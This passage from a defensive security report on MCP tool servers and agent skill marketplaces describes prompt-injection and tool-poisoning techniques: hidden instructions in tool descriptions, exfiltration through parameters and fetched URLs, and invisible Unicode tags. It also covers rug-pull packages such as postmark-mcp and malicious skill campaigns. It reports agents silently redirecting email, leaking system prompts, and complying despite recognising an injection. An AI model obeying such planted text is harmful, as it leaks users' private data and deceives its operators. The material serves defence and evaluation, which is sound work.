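Lockdown mode has also had flaws. Aikido (2026) reports that versions up to 1.0.2 could misidentify who had permission to change the code, which let outsiders' text through. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a shared server that ran every user's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

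A user who connects the server with a broad token and leaves lockdown off still meets all three conditions. In May 2026, the NSA still cited the case as an example of blanket access across private and public repositories.

### The helpdesk meets all three conditions

The shop's agent is in the same position, with only four tools from one server:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted text | Way out |
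|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Customer's record | Customer's message | None |
| `fetch_page` | None | Any web page | The address it requests |
| `export_report` | Ticket summaries, saved to a file | None | None, if the folder is private |
| `send_reply` | None | None | Email to any address |

A single `read_ticket` call meets two conditions. Removing `send_reply` wouldn't be enough to prevent a leak, because an attacker could write a ticket that tells the agent to fetch a page whose address contains another customer's phone number. The site's owner would find the number in the server's logs.

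One repair is to remove the address from `send_reply` and let the handler send each answer to the customer on the ticket. This stops the agent from emailing outsiders. But the attacker may be the customer on ticket 4182, and the agent could still read somebody else's ticket and include it in the reply. So the server should also limit `read_ticket` to the open ticket, and the shop's own software, rather than the model, should specify which ticket that is. Each ticket also needs a fresh context, or the model could repeat the previous customer's record.

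With both limits in place, the agent's emails can show a customer only that customer's own record. The agent can still leak the record it is working on through `fetch_page`, so the shop would have to restrict that tool to a few sites, such as its own and its delivery company's.

The shop's agent could no longer look up a customer's earlier tickets unless the server specifically allowed it, send a copy to a supplier, or read a page that a customer mentioned. A support worker would have to do those things.

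### Breaking a chain, and what it costs

Narrower scopes are the most direct remedy. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token with read access to the public repository alone would have prevented the GitHub theft. But if the user then asks the agent to fix a failing build, it needs permission to write code, and the task after that may involve a different repository. Users tend to grant broad access at the start to avoid being interrupted for each new permission.

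A read-only mode removes the tools that change things. In GitHub's version, the agent can read issues, pull requests and code but cannot push changes. This would have prevented it from creating the pull request that leaked the data, but also from fixing the build.

A read-only mode prevents only the data leaks that require writing. Researchers at General Analysis demonstrated such a leak in 2025 with the MCP server of Supabase, a database company. Willison (2025) describes how a developer asks an agent to list recent support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. The agent's database account bypasses the rules that limit which rows a user may see, so the agent can follow the instructions and copy private data into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

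Supabase now recommends read-only mode by default, which runs queries through a database account that can't write. That would have prevented the copying. However, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, since the agent can still read private data. Another tool could send that data out, and that tool might look read-only too, as `fetch_page` does. Supabase said no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Its main advice is to connect agents only to test data, which is reasonable for a developer building an application but impossible for a helpdesk that answers real customers.

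Splitting tools between agents keeps more of them available. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. The shop could give `fetch_page` to one agent with no access to the database, and `read_ticket` and `send_reply` to another. The split fails if the first agent passes on a free-text summary, because the summary may contain the page's instructions. The first agent should return something more limited that the shop's software can check, such as a delivery date or one of a few fixed answers. The second agent then receives nothing else from the page. It still reads customers' messages, so it also needs the limits on tickets and addresses.

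GitHub's lockdown mode instead limits the untrusted text an agent can see, which causes problems for projects that depend on the public. GitHub says users may need to turn it off for tasks such as sorting incoming issues and detecting spam, since the agent has to read public submissions to do them.

Asking a person to approve risky steps keeps all of the agent's functions available but relies on that person paying attention. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but people who approve nearly every request are likely to miss a harmful one.

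Parkinson and colleagues propose lending permissions for minutes at a time, at a price the agent can see. The price rises as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If $\phi$ is the share of that combination that the session already has, the multiplier is

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\phi}$$

The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The program that issues credentials refuses to grant the third at any price. In a simulated build repair, an agent that read the code first and borrowed write access only when it was ready held that access for 6 minutes instead of 20. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the idea, and it is not yet known whether real agents would respond to such prices.

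Their rule is also stricter than Meta's. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and later open private data in the same session if it first loses the ability to communicate. Parkinson and colleagues count every property the session has ever had, so their rule would block access to the private data. Meta's rule permits more work, but it is safe only if the agent cannot communicate while the data is in its context. Some legitimate jobs need an exception under either rule. For example, an agent that moves private code into a public repository after reading public comments needs all three properties, so the owner has to approve that step or have a trusted program clean the input first.

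## Tool descriptions and results that carry instructions to the model

In the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, outsiders put instructions to the model in an issue or a support ticket. A tool's publisher can reach the model more directly by hiding instructions in the tool's definition, because the model reads every definition before it starts work. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this practice tool poisoning.

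### How one server changes the use of another's tools

Suppose the shop connects a second server, from a different developer, with a single tool called `track_parcel`. An attack could run as follows:

1. The host connects and receives the definition. Its description explains how to track a parcel, then adds a rule that all replies to customers must go to a certain address, supposedly a forwarding service.
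2. The host puts this description in the model's context, next to the helpdesk's four definitions.
3. A support worker asks the agent to answer ticket 4182, which has nothing to do with parcels.
4. The model writes the answer and calls `send_reply` with the attacker's address.
5. The helpdesk's handler sends the email.

The agent never calls `track_parcel`, so its log shows only calls to the helpdesk, which the shop trusts. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in the code editor Cursor, using an email tool from one server and a malicious tool from another that supposedly added two numbers. Cursor's agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and its messages to the user did not mention the change.

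The instruction can also stay inactive until something in the conversation triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool whose description told the model to send the whole conversation to the server once it contained a common phrase such as "thank you".

If the handler takes the address from the ticket, as in one of the earlier helpdesk repairs, no tool description can redirect the email. A description could still change what the email says.

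Hostile text in a tool's result reaches the model only after a call, whereas a description is in the context from the start and stays there. The text in a result is also often written by a stranger with no control over the server, such as the customer who wrote the ticket. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers have to word the two differently. When attack texts written for tool results were put in descriptions, they worked 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, against 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model attends to a result because it is the newest text in the context, while a description needs to specify when to act and give a plausible reason. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to the other.

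### Parameters as a way out for data

An attacker can also get the model to put private data into an argument of the poisoned tool itself. In Invariant Labs' other demonstration, the adding tool had a third parameter for a text note. Its description contained instructions to read Cursor's MCP configuration file, which often contains credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, and to pass both in the note. The agent followed the instructions. Cursor prompted the user to approve the call, but even the expanded view did not show the whole argument, so the user could not see the key.

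The description may not need to contain any instruction. In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Pearcy (2025) kept a plain description of a tool that adds two numbers and only added parameters. In Claude Desktop with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model filled a parameter called `conversation_history` with the conversation so far, and one called `system_prompt` with Claude Desktop's standing instructions to the model. Given other parameter names, the model supplied the tools on every connected server and the inputs and outputs of earlier calls to them. If the shop's parcel tool had such a parameter, a call to it could include the customer's record that `read_ticket` had just returned. Pearcy notes that the responses varied between attempts and gives no success rate.

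McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, got similar results from GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. They described a made-up function in the user's message, and the models wrote out their system prompts as its arguments. The tendency to fill in whatever arguments a function lists is therefore not specific to MCP or to one company's models. The experiment is weaker evidence about third-party tools, because the user was the attacker.

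Pearcy recommends that hosts refuse to run tools with unused parameters. This would be hard to enforce, since the host can't see a remote server's code. It would also miss the most important version of the attack, in which the handler uses the parameters to send their contents to an outside address. A host can do more by showing the user the full arguments before each call.

### How often models comply

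To build MCPTox, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added a poisoned tool definition to the model's context, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it wrote. An attack counted as successful if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to do the harm. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, changed one argument in a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient.

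Those models are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 and, unlike Wang and colleagues, let the tools run. They combined each model with 45 attack scenarios and 12 ways of connecting a model to tools, 11 of them frameworks (software libraries for building agents). Each agent had five legitimate tools, one malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. They counted an attack as successful if the agent made a call aimed at the attacker's address, read a planted file or used a forbidden tool, or if the attacker's server received a request.

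Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 graded runs, or 22.9%, with very large differences between models:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the attacker's server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of the total. This figure is a minimum because, in about half of the successful attacks, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that was designed to record the call but forward nothing.

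Compliance rates from different tests are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 complied in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox but in only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, which used different attacks and possibly a different version of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure whether each model could complete the tasks without poisoning, so a low rate may partly come from a model that uses tools badly. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4.8 less well, since it explicitly refused in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 10 runs, and in 4 of them it called the text a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

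Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and attributed this to their being better at following instructions. The 2026 results don't support that as a general rule. Anthropic's newest models did far better than its previous ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than their size or age. The scenarios came from published techniques, so the best models may have been trained on similar attacks. Every model also faced the same scenarios. An attacker who adapts the wording to the model, as VIPER-MCP did with its requests, would probably succeed more often.

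In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested four older OpenAI models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls linked the hostile text to the harm. Attacks succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs with poisoned tool definitions, and in 34.5% of 863 runs with malicious servers that could also return hostile results. Testing definitions alone therefore understates what a hostile publisher can do.

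A model that resists suspicious wording may still be vulnerable to a malicious tool whose wording isn't suspicious. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tools that web pages offer to an agent. Average success rates ranged from 0% to 59% across the attacks that relied on how the attacker described a tool. Two other attacks relied only on the malicious tool being available, and they averaged 94% and 100%.

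### How common poisoned tools are

These experiments measure what happens once a poisoned tool is connected, but studies disagree widely about how many such tools exist. Kraishan found none in the August 2026 registry census. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported tool poisoning in about 5.5% of servers. Padilla flagged more than a tenth of the servers in the July 2026 audit.

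| Study | Servers | Flagged for tool poisoning | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the public registry | 0 | Four text patterns, applied to definitions found in source code |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | About 5.5% | Automatic analysis of source code |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | 47 (11.4%) | Known phrases and two tests of the server's behaviour |

Padilla's category combines three checks. The first searches tool descriptions for phrases typical of prompt injection. The second sends the server a made-up tool definition inside an argument and looks for it in later responses. A server that merely repeats its input would fail this check, even if its publisher is honest. The third looks for definitions that change during a session without notice. Padilla's scoring system gives a phrase match alone fewer than 40 points out of 100, and the scanner's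 standard report omits findings below 40, so the other two checks may have flagged most of the 47 servers. Padilla has not measured how many of the flags are correct.

The 5.5%, which would be about 104 of the 1,899 servers, also comes from a detector. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes the method as static analysis and a "hybrid analysis pipeline", which can find suspicious text but can't show that anyone meant harm. Kraishan suggests that published rates of MCP flaws may differ as much because of how researchers set up their detectors as because of the servers.

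Harmless descriptions contain instructions too, which makes false alarms likely. For example, the description of the helpdesk's own `read_ticket` includes "Use before replying". Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner and ran it on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. It flagged nine of them (7.2%), six because they referred to another tool on the same server. A scanner with that error rate could produce figures like those of Hasan and colleagues or Padilla even if no tools were poisoned.

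Kraishan found no overt poisoning in 14,353 servers and calculates that the true rate is at most 0.027%, but the scan could have missed cases. The scanner's four patterns match orders to ignore earlier instructions, to hide something from the user or to read credential files first, and the emphatic tags that published attacks use. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it could not check the definitions in the rest. If each of those 4,238 repositories counts as one server, the same formula gives a limit of about 0.09%. Kraishan also checked flagged findings by hand, but these patterns never matched anything, so that check could not test how well they work.

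A pattern search also can't see several kinds of poisoning:

- Instructions in another language, in code or in invisible characters.
- Instructions phrased as a company policy instead of an order.
- Parameters such as `conversation_history`, which draw out data without any instruction.
- Definitions that a remote server sends to users but that differ from its published code.

Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner caught only 20 of their 45 scenarios. It missed attacks in other languages. An attack written in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance step succeeded in 66% of runs, far above the overall average.

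The registry probably contains very little poisoning of the kind used in demonstrations. Nobody has measured the rate of disguised poisoning, and neither 5.5% nor 11.4% is a sound estimate of the share of hostile servers. Even if the rate is low, users of a popular server are at risk if its publisher turns hostile.

### Showing, comparing and separating

Invariant Labs proposed three defences in 2025, but few agent frameworks have adopted any part of them. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the 11 frameworks they tested inspected tool descriptions, limited their length or compared them with an earlier copy.

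**Showing users the full definition** lets an attentive person notice a rule about email in a parcel tool. The host needs to show the parameters as well as the description, and to show the complete arguments before each call. But the text on the screen can differ from the text the model reads. Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers, includes "tag" characters that screens usually don't display. Embrace The Red's *MCP* reports that Claude could read instructions written in tag characters while a user who inspected the definition saw nothing unusual. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this an "approval-view fidelity gap" and examines it in three independent server implementations. Shaikh and Montaruli's invisible-text attack failed in all 209 runs, but it used other kinds of hidden characters. A host can close the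 gap by removing invisible characters before the user or the model gets the text.

Asking for approval has another weakness. Pearcy changed the adding tool's description to instruct the model to create a file with another server's tool if the user declined the call. When the user declined, the agent created the file without asking again.

**Comparing the definition with an approved copy** means that the host stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the tool's name, description and parameters, and stops if the definition no longer matches it. This detects changes made after approval, but if the parcel tool's description was hostile from the start, it would pass the check. The comparison also does not cover tool results, which change with every call.

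**Separating servers from each other** is the only one of the three that still works when nobody recognises the hostile text. The shop could run `track_parcel` in a separate agent that receives only a parcel number and returns a checked delivery date, as it could for `fetch_page`. The description would then never enter the context of the agent that writes to customers, and the separate agent would have no customer records to put in a parameter. This is less convenient, because many people connect several servers so that one agent can combine them. Rules that track where data came from can allow some of these combinations.

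A modest form of separation is to refuse two tools with the same name. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in the 2026 test, does this. Attacks succeeded in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the other frameworks. The refusal blocked the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name, but an attacker can avoid it by choosing a new name.

Adoption is slow partly because each maker assigns the job to someone else. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's development kit pointed to review by the host. LangChain, a widely used framework, replied that its library should pass information on unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, the maker of the Haystack framework, treat connected servers as trusted, so the user has to vet them. That assumption is fair when a developer wrote both the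 agent and the server, but it fits poorly with a public registry, where anyone can publish and most users have no practical way to check what a stranger's tool definition will make their model do.

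## Malicious publishers and tools that change after approval

A host that compares tool definitions with approved copies won't detect a change to a tool's handler, because the definition stays the same. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* points out that MCP has no way to verify that a tool still runs the code reviewed at installation. Whoever controls the publisher's releases can therefore change what an approved tool does, and many users will receive the change as a routine update.

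### How hostile code arrives

A publisher can release a useful tool, wait until people rely on it, and then add something harmful. Security researchers call this a rug pull. It requires no break-in, since the publisher already has the right to release new versions.

An attacker can also hijack an honest publisher. In November 2025, a worm (a self-spreading program) called Sha1-Hulud infected packages on npm, including the MCP server of Postman, a company that makes tools for testing web services. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), the malicious code steals tokens. An attacker who has a developer's publishing token can release infected versions of that developer's other packages.

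Other attackers count on users getting a name slightly wrong. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes `mcp-server-postgres`, a package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. Its name lacked the publisher's prefix that the official package has. During installation, npm ran the fake package's script, which sent out the machine's name and other information about it before any agent could call a tool.

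The harmful code may also be in a dependency, a package that the server's developer used but did not write. A server can have dozens of these, and an attacker who compromises one can reach every server that installs it. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* warns that attackers on npm published their code as patch releases, the smallest kind of update. Even servers that accepted only patch releases were therefore exposed. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a variant of the worm hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the public library of Python code, and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants.

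### postmark-mcp, one added line

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their own software. It offered an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' email. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The attack ran as follows:

1. A developer copied Postmark's code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name.
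2. The first 15 versions worked as expected.
3. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line. It put the developer's own address on every outgoing email as a BCC, a recipient whom the others can't see.
4. The emails still reached the right people, and the model received a normal result.
5. Koi asked the developer for an explanation and got no answer, but the developer deleted the package from npm. The deletion did not affect copies that users had already installed.

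Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had never published its server on npm before the incident. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

Koi mainly describes a trusted developer who turned on users, and notes that the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Postmark describes an impersonator who built trust on purpose. Both descriptions fit the known facts, but they suggest different precautions. A user who looked for the package in Postmark's documentation could have avoided it from the first version. A user who accepted it as an unofficial copy would have had to review version 1.0.16 before installing it.

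Nobody knows how much email the developer received. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed. If both download figures are right, nearly all the downloads came within about a week. That fits poorly with Koi's account of a tool developers had come to use daily. Some of the downloads may have been automated.

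The helpdesk's publisher could do the same to the shop by adding a BCC in the handler for `send_reply`. Taking the customer's address from the ticket would not prevent this, because the publisher controls the handler that looks it up. A support worker who approved each call would see the correct address and text, since the handler adds the extra recipient afterwards. A firewall that let the server contact only the email service would not block the copy, because it is sent through that service.

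### How registries screen new entries

OX Security placed a test entry in 9 of 11 MCP registries, which suggests that getting a hostile entry listed was easy in most of them. OX's summary does not name the registries or describe their checks, so it is unclear which registries are safer or what stopped the entry at the other two.

Researchers know more about marketplaces for skills, and they have studied ClawHub the most. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days.

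Early in that boom, publishing on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how attackers exploited this in a campaign called ClawHavoc. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

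ClawHub now runs automatic scanners on its listings. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists three scanners each for ClawHub, skills.sh and skillmd.com, and none for SkillsMP or skills.rest. One of ClawHub's scanners recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills it had analysed, so users can learn little from its warnings.

The scanners also disagree with one another. Xiong and Zhang compared the three that ClawHub displayed in June 2026 and found disagreement on 23,702 of 61,990 skills (38%). Two reviewers then judged 180 skills by hand without seeing the scanners' results. Each scanner had flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. The reviewers were looking for more than malice, so these figures don't measure how much malware the scanners missed. The security firm AIR tested scanners more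 directly by building a harmless fake skill that could have hidden a real attack. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

### How many skills are malicious

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found mainly the kinds of theft and remote control that attackers already carry out through ordinary software packages. A few skills exploited the agent itself. One stayed active by using the agent's lifecycle hooks (commands that an agent runs at set moments) instead of the operating system's startup settings.

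A skill can also split an attack between its text and its code. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations that tells the agent to finish by running a "backup" script, which uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. The instruction looks like a sensible precaution, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instruction and the script together to recognise the theft.

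Three studies counted malicious skills by using a program to pick out suspicious ones from a large collection, then having people decide which were malicious. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran their candidates in isolated containers that held fake keys, and recorded whether each skill sent the keys anywhere or contacted undisclosed addresses. Of 4,287 candidates, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers reviewed those by hand. Zhao and colleagues also ran their candidates before reviewing them. In *MalSkills* (2026), two reviewers examined every flagged skill and a third settled disagreements.

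| Study | Skills searched | Candidates | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and SkillsMP | 4,287 | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | 620 | 400 (about 0.3%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 from ClawHub | 2,473 | 627 (0.95%) |

ClawHub's higher rate comes almost entirely from two accounts, which published 552 of the 627 malicious skills. The remaining 75 make up about 0.11% of the collection, close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found elsewhere. In their study, one actor was behind 54% of the cases. The number of malicious listings therefore depends heavily on how many copies a few attackers upload.

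The counts also go out of date quickly. Zhao and colleagues collected their skills on 20 April 2026, and by 15 July they could identify only 23 of the 627 in the registry. ClawHub still listed those 23 but had labelled them malicious or suspicious.

Yang and colleagues rechecked two of the published collections. They removed duplicates from the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, which left 193, and judged 148 of these malicious. Of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills, they accepted only 95 as malicious. They considered 34 benign and the other 28 either risky without being hostile or of unclear intent. Liu and colleagues had treated the removal of all 157 from the marketplaces as confirmation of their results. If Yang and colleagues are right, the marketplaces also removed dozens of skills that were not attacks.

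Other errors make the counts too low. Reviewers saw only skills that a program had already flagged. Liu and colleagues stopped each test run after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before acting could have passed. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in an archive of ClawHub, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

The evidence suggests that 0.1% to 1% of listings were malicious when the researchers collected them. A user's risk depends on which skills they install, which none of these studies measured. Visible signs of quality are of limited help, because attackers have faked them and most listings have none. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment.

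### Silent drift in the MCP registry

An entry in the public MCP registry can also change while its name stays the same. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the August 2026 census that had published more than one version. Of these, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed their description, the packages they install from or their remote addresses. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

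| Change | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even if the publisher only corrected a typo, so the 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds. The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more. If the registry entry for the shop's parcel server began to point to a different host, the developer might have switched hosting companies, or someone might have taken over the developer's account. The entry would look the same either way, and MCP would not notify the shop.

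Kraishan believes most of the 370 moves were routine, but the study did not contact any of the servers, so the number of hostile moves is unknown.

An installed client will connect to the new host if its software looks the name up again. A client that saved the old address will keep using it, which creates a different risk if the developer lets the old domain expire and a stranger registers it.

The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, because its version records have no field for them. A publisher could add a hidden instruction to a tool's description, or a parameter that collects the conversation, without changing the registry record. The operator of a remote server can make such a change without even publishing a new version. The census therefore understates how much servers change.

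Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was under a day, though the mean was 10.3 days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. This goes too far, since the median appears to be measured from a server's first listing, and most people install a server later. Many of the same-day changes may be developers correcting a new entry. The median gap between later changes was one day, which is a better reason not to rely on a single review, although a few very active publishers may account for much of it (one server had 1,159 versions).

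Servers with silent changes also had almost three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. Kraishan thinks the most likely explanation is that careless development leads to both.

Kraishan recommends that the registry record the tool definitions for each version and require new consent when a server moves to another host. Until the registry does this, a client can store the host and the package's hash at first installation and warn the user if either changes. The user would still have to check with the publisher whether the move was genuine.

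### Version pins, lock files and hashes

The shop's launch entry specifies `example-helpdesk-server@1.4.2`, a version pin that makes the launcher install that release even if newer ones exist. According to Bishop Fox, postmark-mcp users who had pinned an earlier version were unaffected. If an entry specifies no version, or specifies "latest", the launcher can install whatever the publisher released most recently.

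The pin applies only to the package it names. The helpdesk package has its own list of dependencies, which usually gives a range of acceptable versions:

```json
"dependencies": { "example-http": "^2.3.0" }
```

The caret (`^`) allows any release from 2.3.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0. Two installations of helpdesk version 1.4.2, a week apart, may therefore contain different code. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, along with a hash of each:

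```json
"node_modules/example-http": {
  "version": "2.3.4",
  "integrity": "sha512-..."
}
```

The installer hashes each package it downloads and stops if the hash differs from the one recorded in the lock file. This blocks newer releases as well as altered copies of the old one, but only if the installer reads the lock file.

Zorz reports that James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight examined an administrator's workstation on which AI coding assistants started their MCP servers with uvx, a launcher for Python packages. The configuration fixed each server to an exact version, but over five weeks one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including its cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

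The server's developer had supplied a lock file with hashes, but uvx used the package's list of acceptable dependency versions instead. Whenever uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose from the versions then on PyPI. Most launches reused a stored copy of the environment, so the dependencies changed every couple of days rather than at each launch. The servers on this workstation could connect to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, so a hijacked dependency would have had access to them.

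Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at each new installation or build. Corelight did not choose the 35 at random, so this proportion cannot be generalised to all servers. But the weakness is probably common, because it results from the normal behaviour of popular launchers.

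To test a remedy, Corelight froze five servers. It pinned each one to a commit (an exact state of the source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks, and started the installed program directly instead of through the launcher. Over the next two weeks, the five servers started 457 times, and each one's package list always matched the one from installation day, as expected, since nothing was fetching new packages. This confirms that the method works in normal use, though no attacker tried to interfere.

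The measures in this section and the previous one fix different things:

| Measure | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Version pin | The server's own package | The packages it depends on |
| Lock file with hashes | All the server's packages | Remote services that the server contacts |
| Stored hash of a tool definition | What the model reads about the tool | The handler's code |
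| Stored host name of a remote server | Which host the client contacts | Everything that runs on that host |

None of these measures helps if the approved version was already malicious. Someone who locked the fake Postgres package would get the same harmful script each time they installed it.

### What freezing costs

A frozen server also keeps its flaws. If the shop had frozen mcp-remote at version 0.1.15, a malicious server could still run commands on the shop's computers. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the outdated packages affected security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning, but a small shop is unlikely to do that.

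The risk from an old dependency depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Of the skills whose dependencies they could identify, 49.6% used a dependency version with a publicly known flaw. But input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

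This suggests that delaying most updates to a skill does little harm. The result doesn't carry over to servers on the internet, where strangers can send requests directly to a login or cryptography library. Li and colleagues also found that 78.3% of the affected skills had a publicly known flaw on the day they were published. Freezing a new release can preserve a known flaw, so a developer should check the dependencies before creating the lock file. Skill authors on ClawHub publish without lock files, so users who want to freeze a skill have to make their own.

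Zorz notes that a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours, so a user who waits a few days before accepting new releases would avoid most of those. Attacks that take longer to notice would require a longer delay. Bishop Fox dates the discovery of postmark-mcp's hidden recipient to 29 September, twelve days after the malicious release, so a week's wait would not have been enough. Urgent security fixes also need an exception, or the delay will leave known flaws open.

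Companies can instead review each update before they move the pin. Docker does this for its catalogue of MCP servers. Each server stays at a fixed commit until someone proposes a newer one. Two AI coding agents then examine the changes and report any risks, and a person makes the final decision. The shop could use such a catalogue, but it would then depend on how well the catalogue's operator reviews updates and how quickly the operator accepts security fixes.

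The shop cannot freeze a remote server, because the code runs on the operator's machine. If the developer of `track_parcel` publishes the source, the shop could run its own frozen copy, though the copy would still depend on the delivery company's live data. Otherwise, the shop has to assume the server may change at any time, and so send it only a parcel number.

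## Reviewing a tool before deployment and what each check misses

A frozen server keeps whatever it contained when it was approved, so someone has to examine it before approving it. Suppose the developer of `track_parcel` publishes the server's source code, and the shop wants to install its own copy. A full review has eight steps. The early ones take little effort and may rule the server out before anyone reads its code.

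| Step | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Servers nobody approved, and risky combinations | What each server's code does |
| 2. Publisher and provenance | Impersonators, and packages that don't match their source code | Honest mistakes, and publishers who turn hostile later |
| 3. Dependencies | Publicly known flaws in other people's packages | Flaws nobody has reported |
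| 4. Source scan | Code that resembles known mistakes | Unfamiliar mistakes, and code on somebody else's machine |
| 5. Tool definitions | Hidden instructions and unnecessary parameters | Disguised instructions, and handlers that do something else |
| 6. Sandbox test | Unexpected files, programs and network connections | Behaviour that starts later or needs real data |
| 7. Approval of a fixed version | Nothing new, but later changes become visible | Harm already present in the approved version |
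| 8. Review on change | New code or wording | Changes on a remote server that leave its definitions alone |

### Inventory, publisher and dependencies

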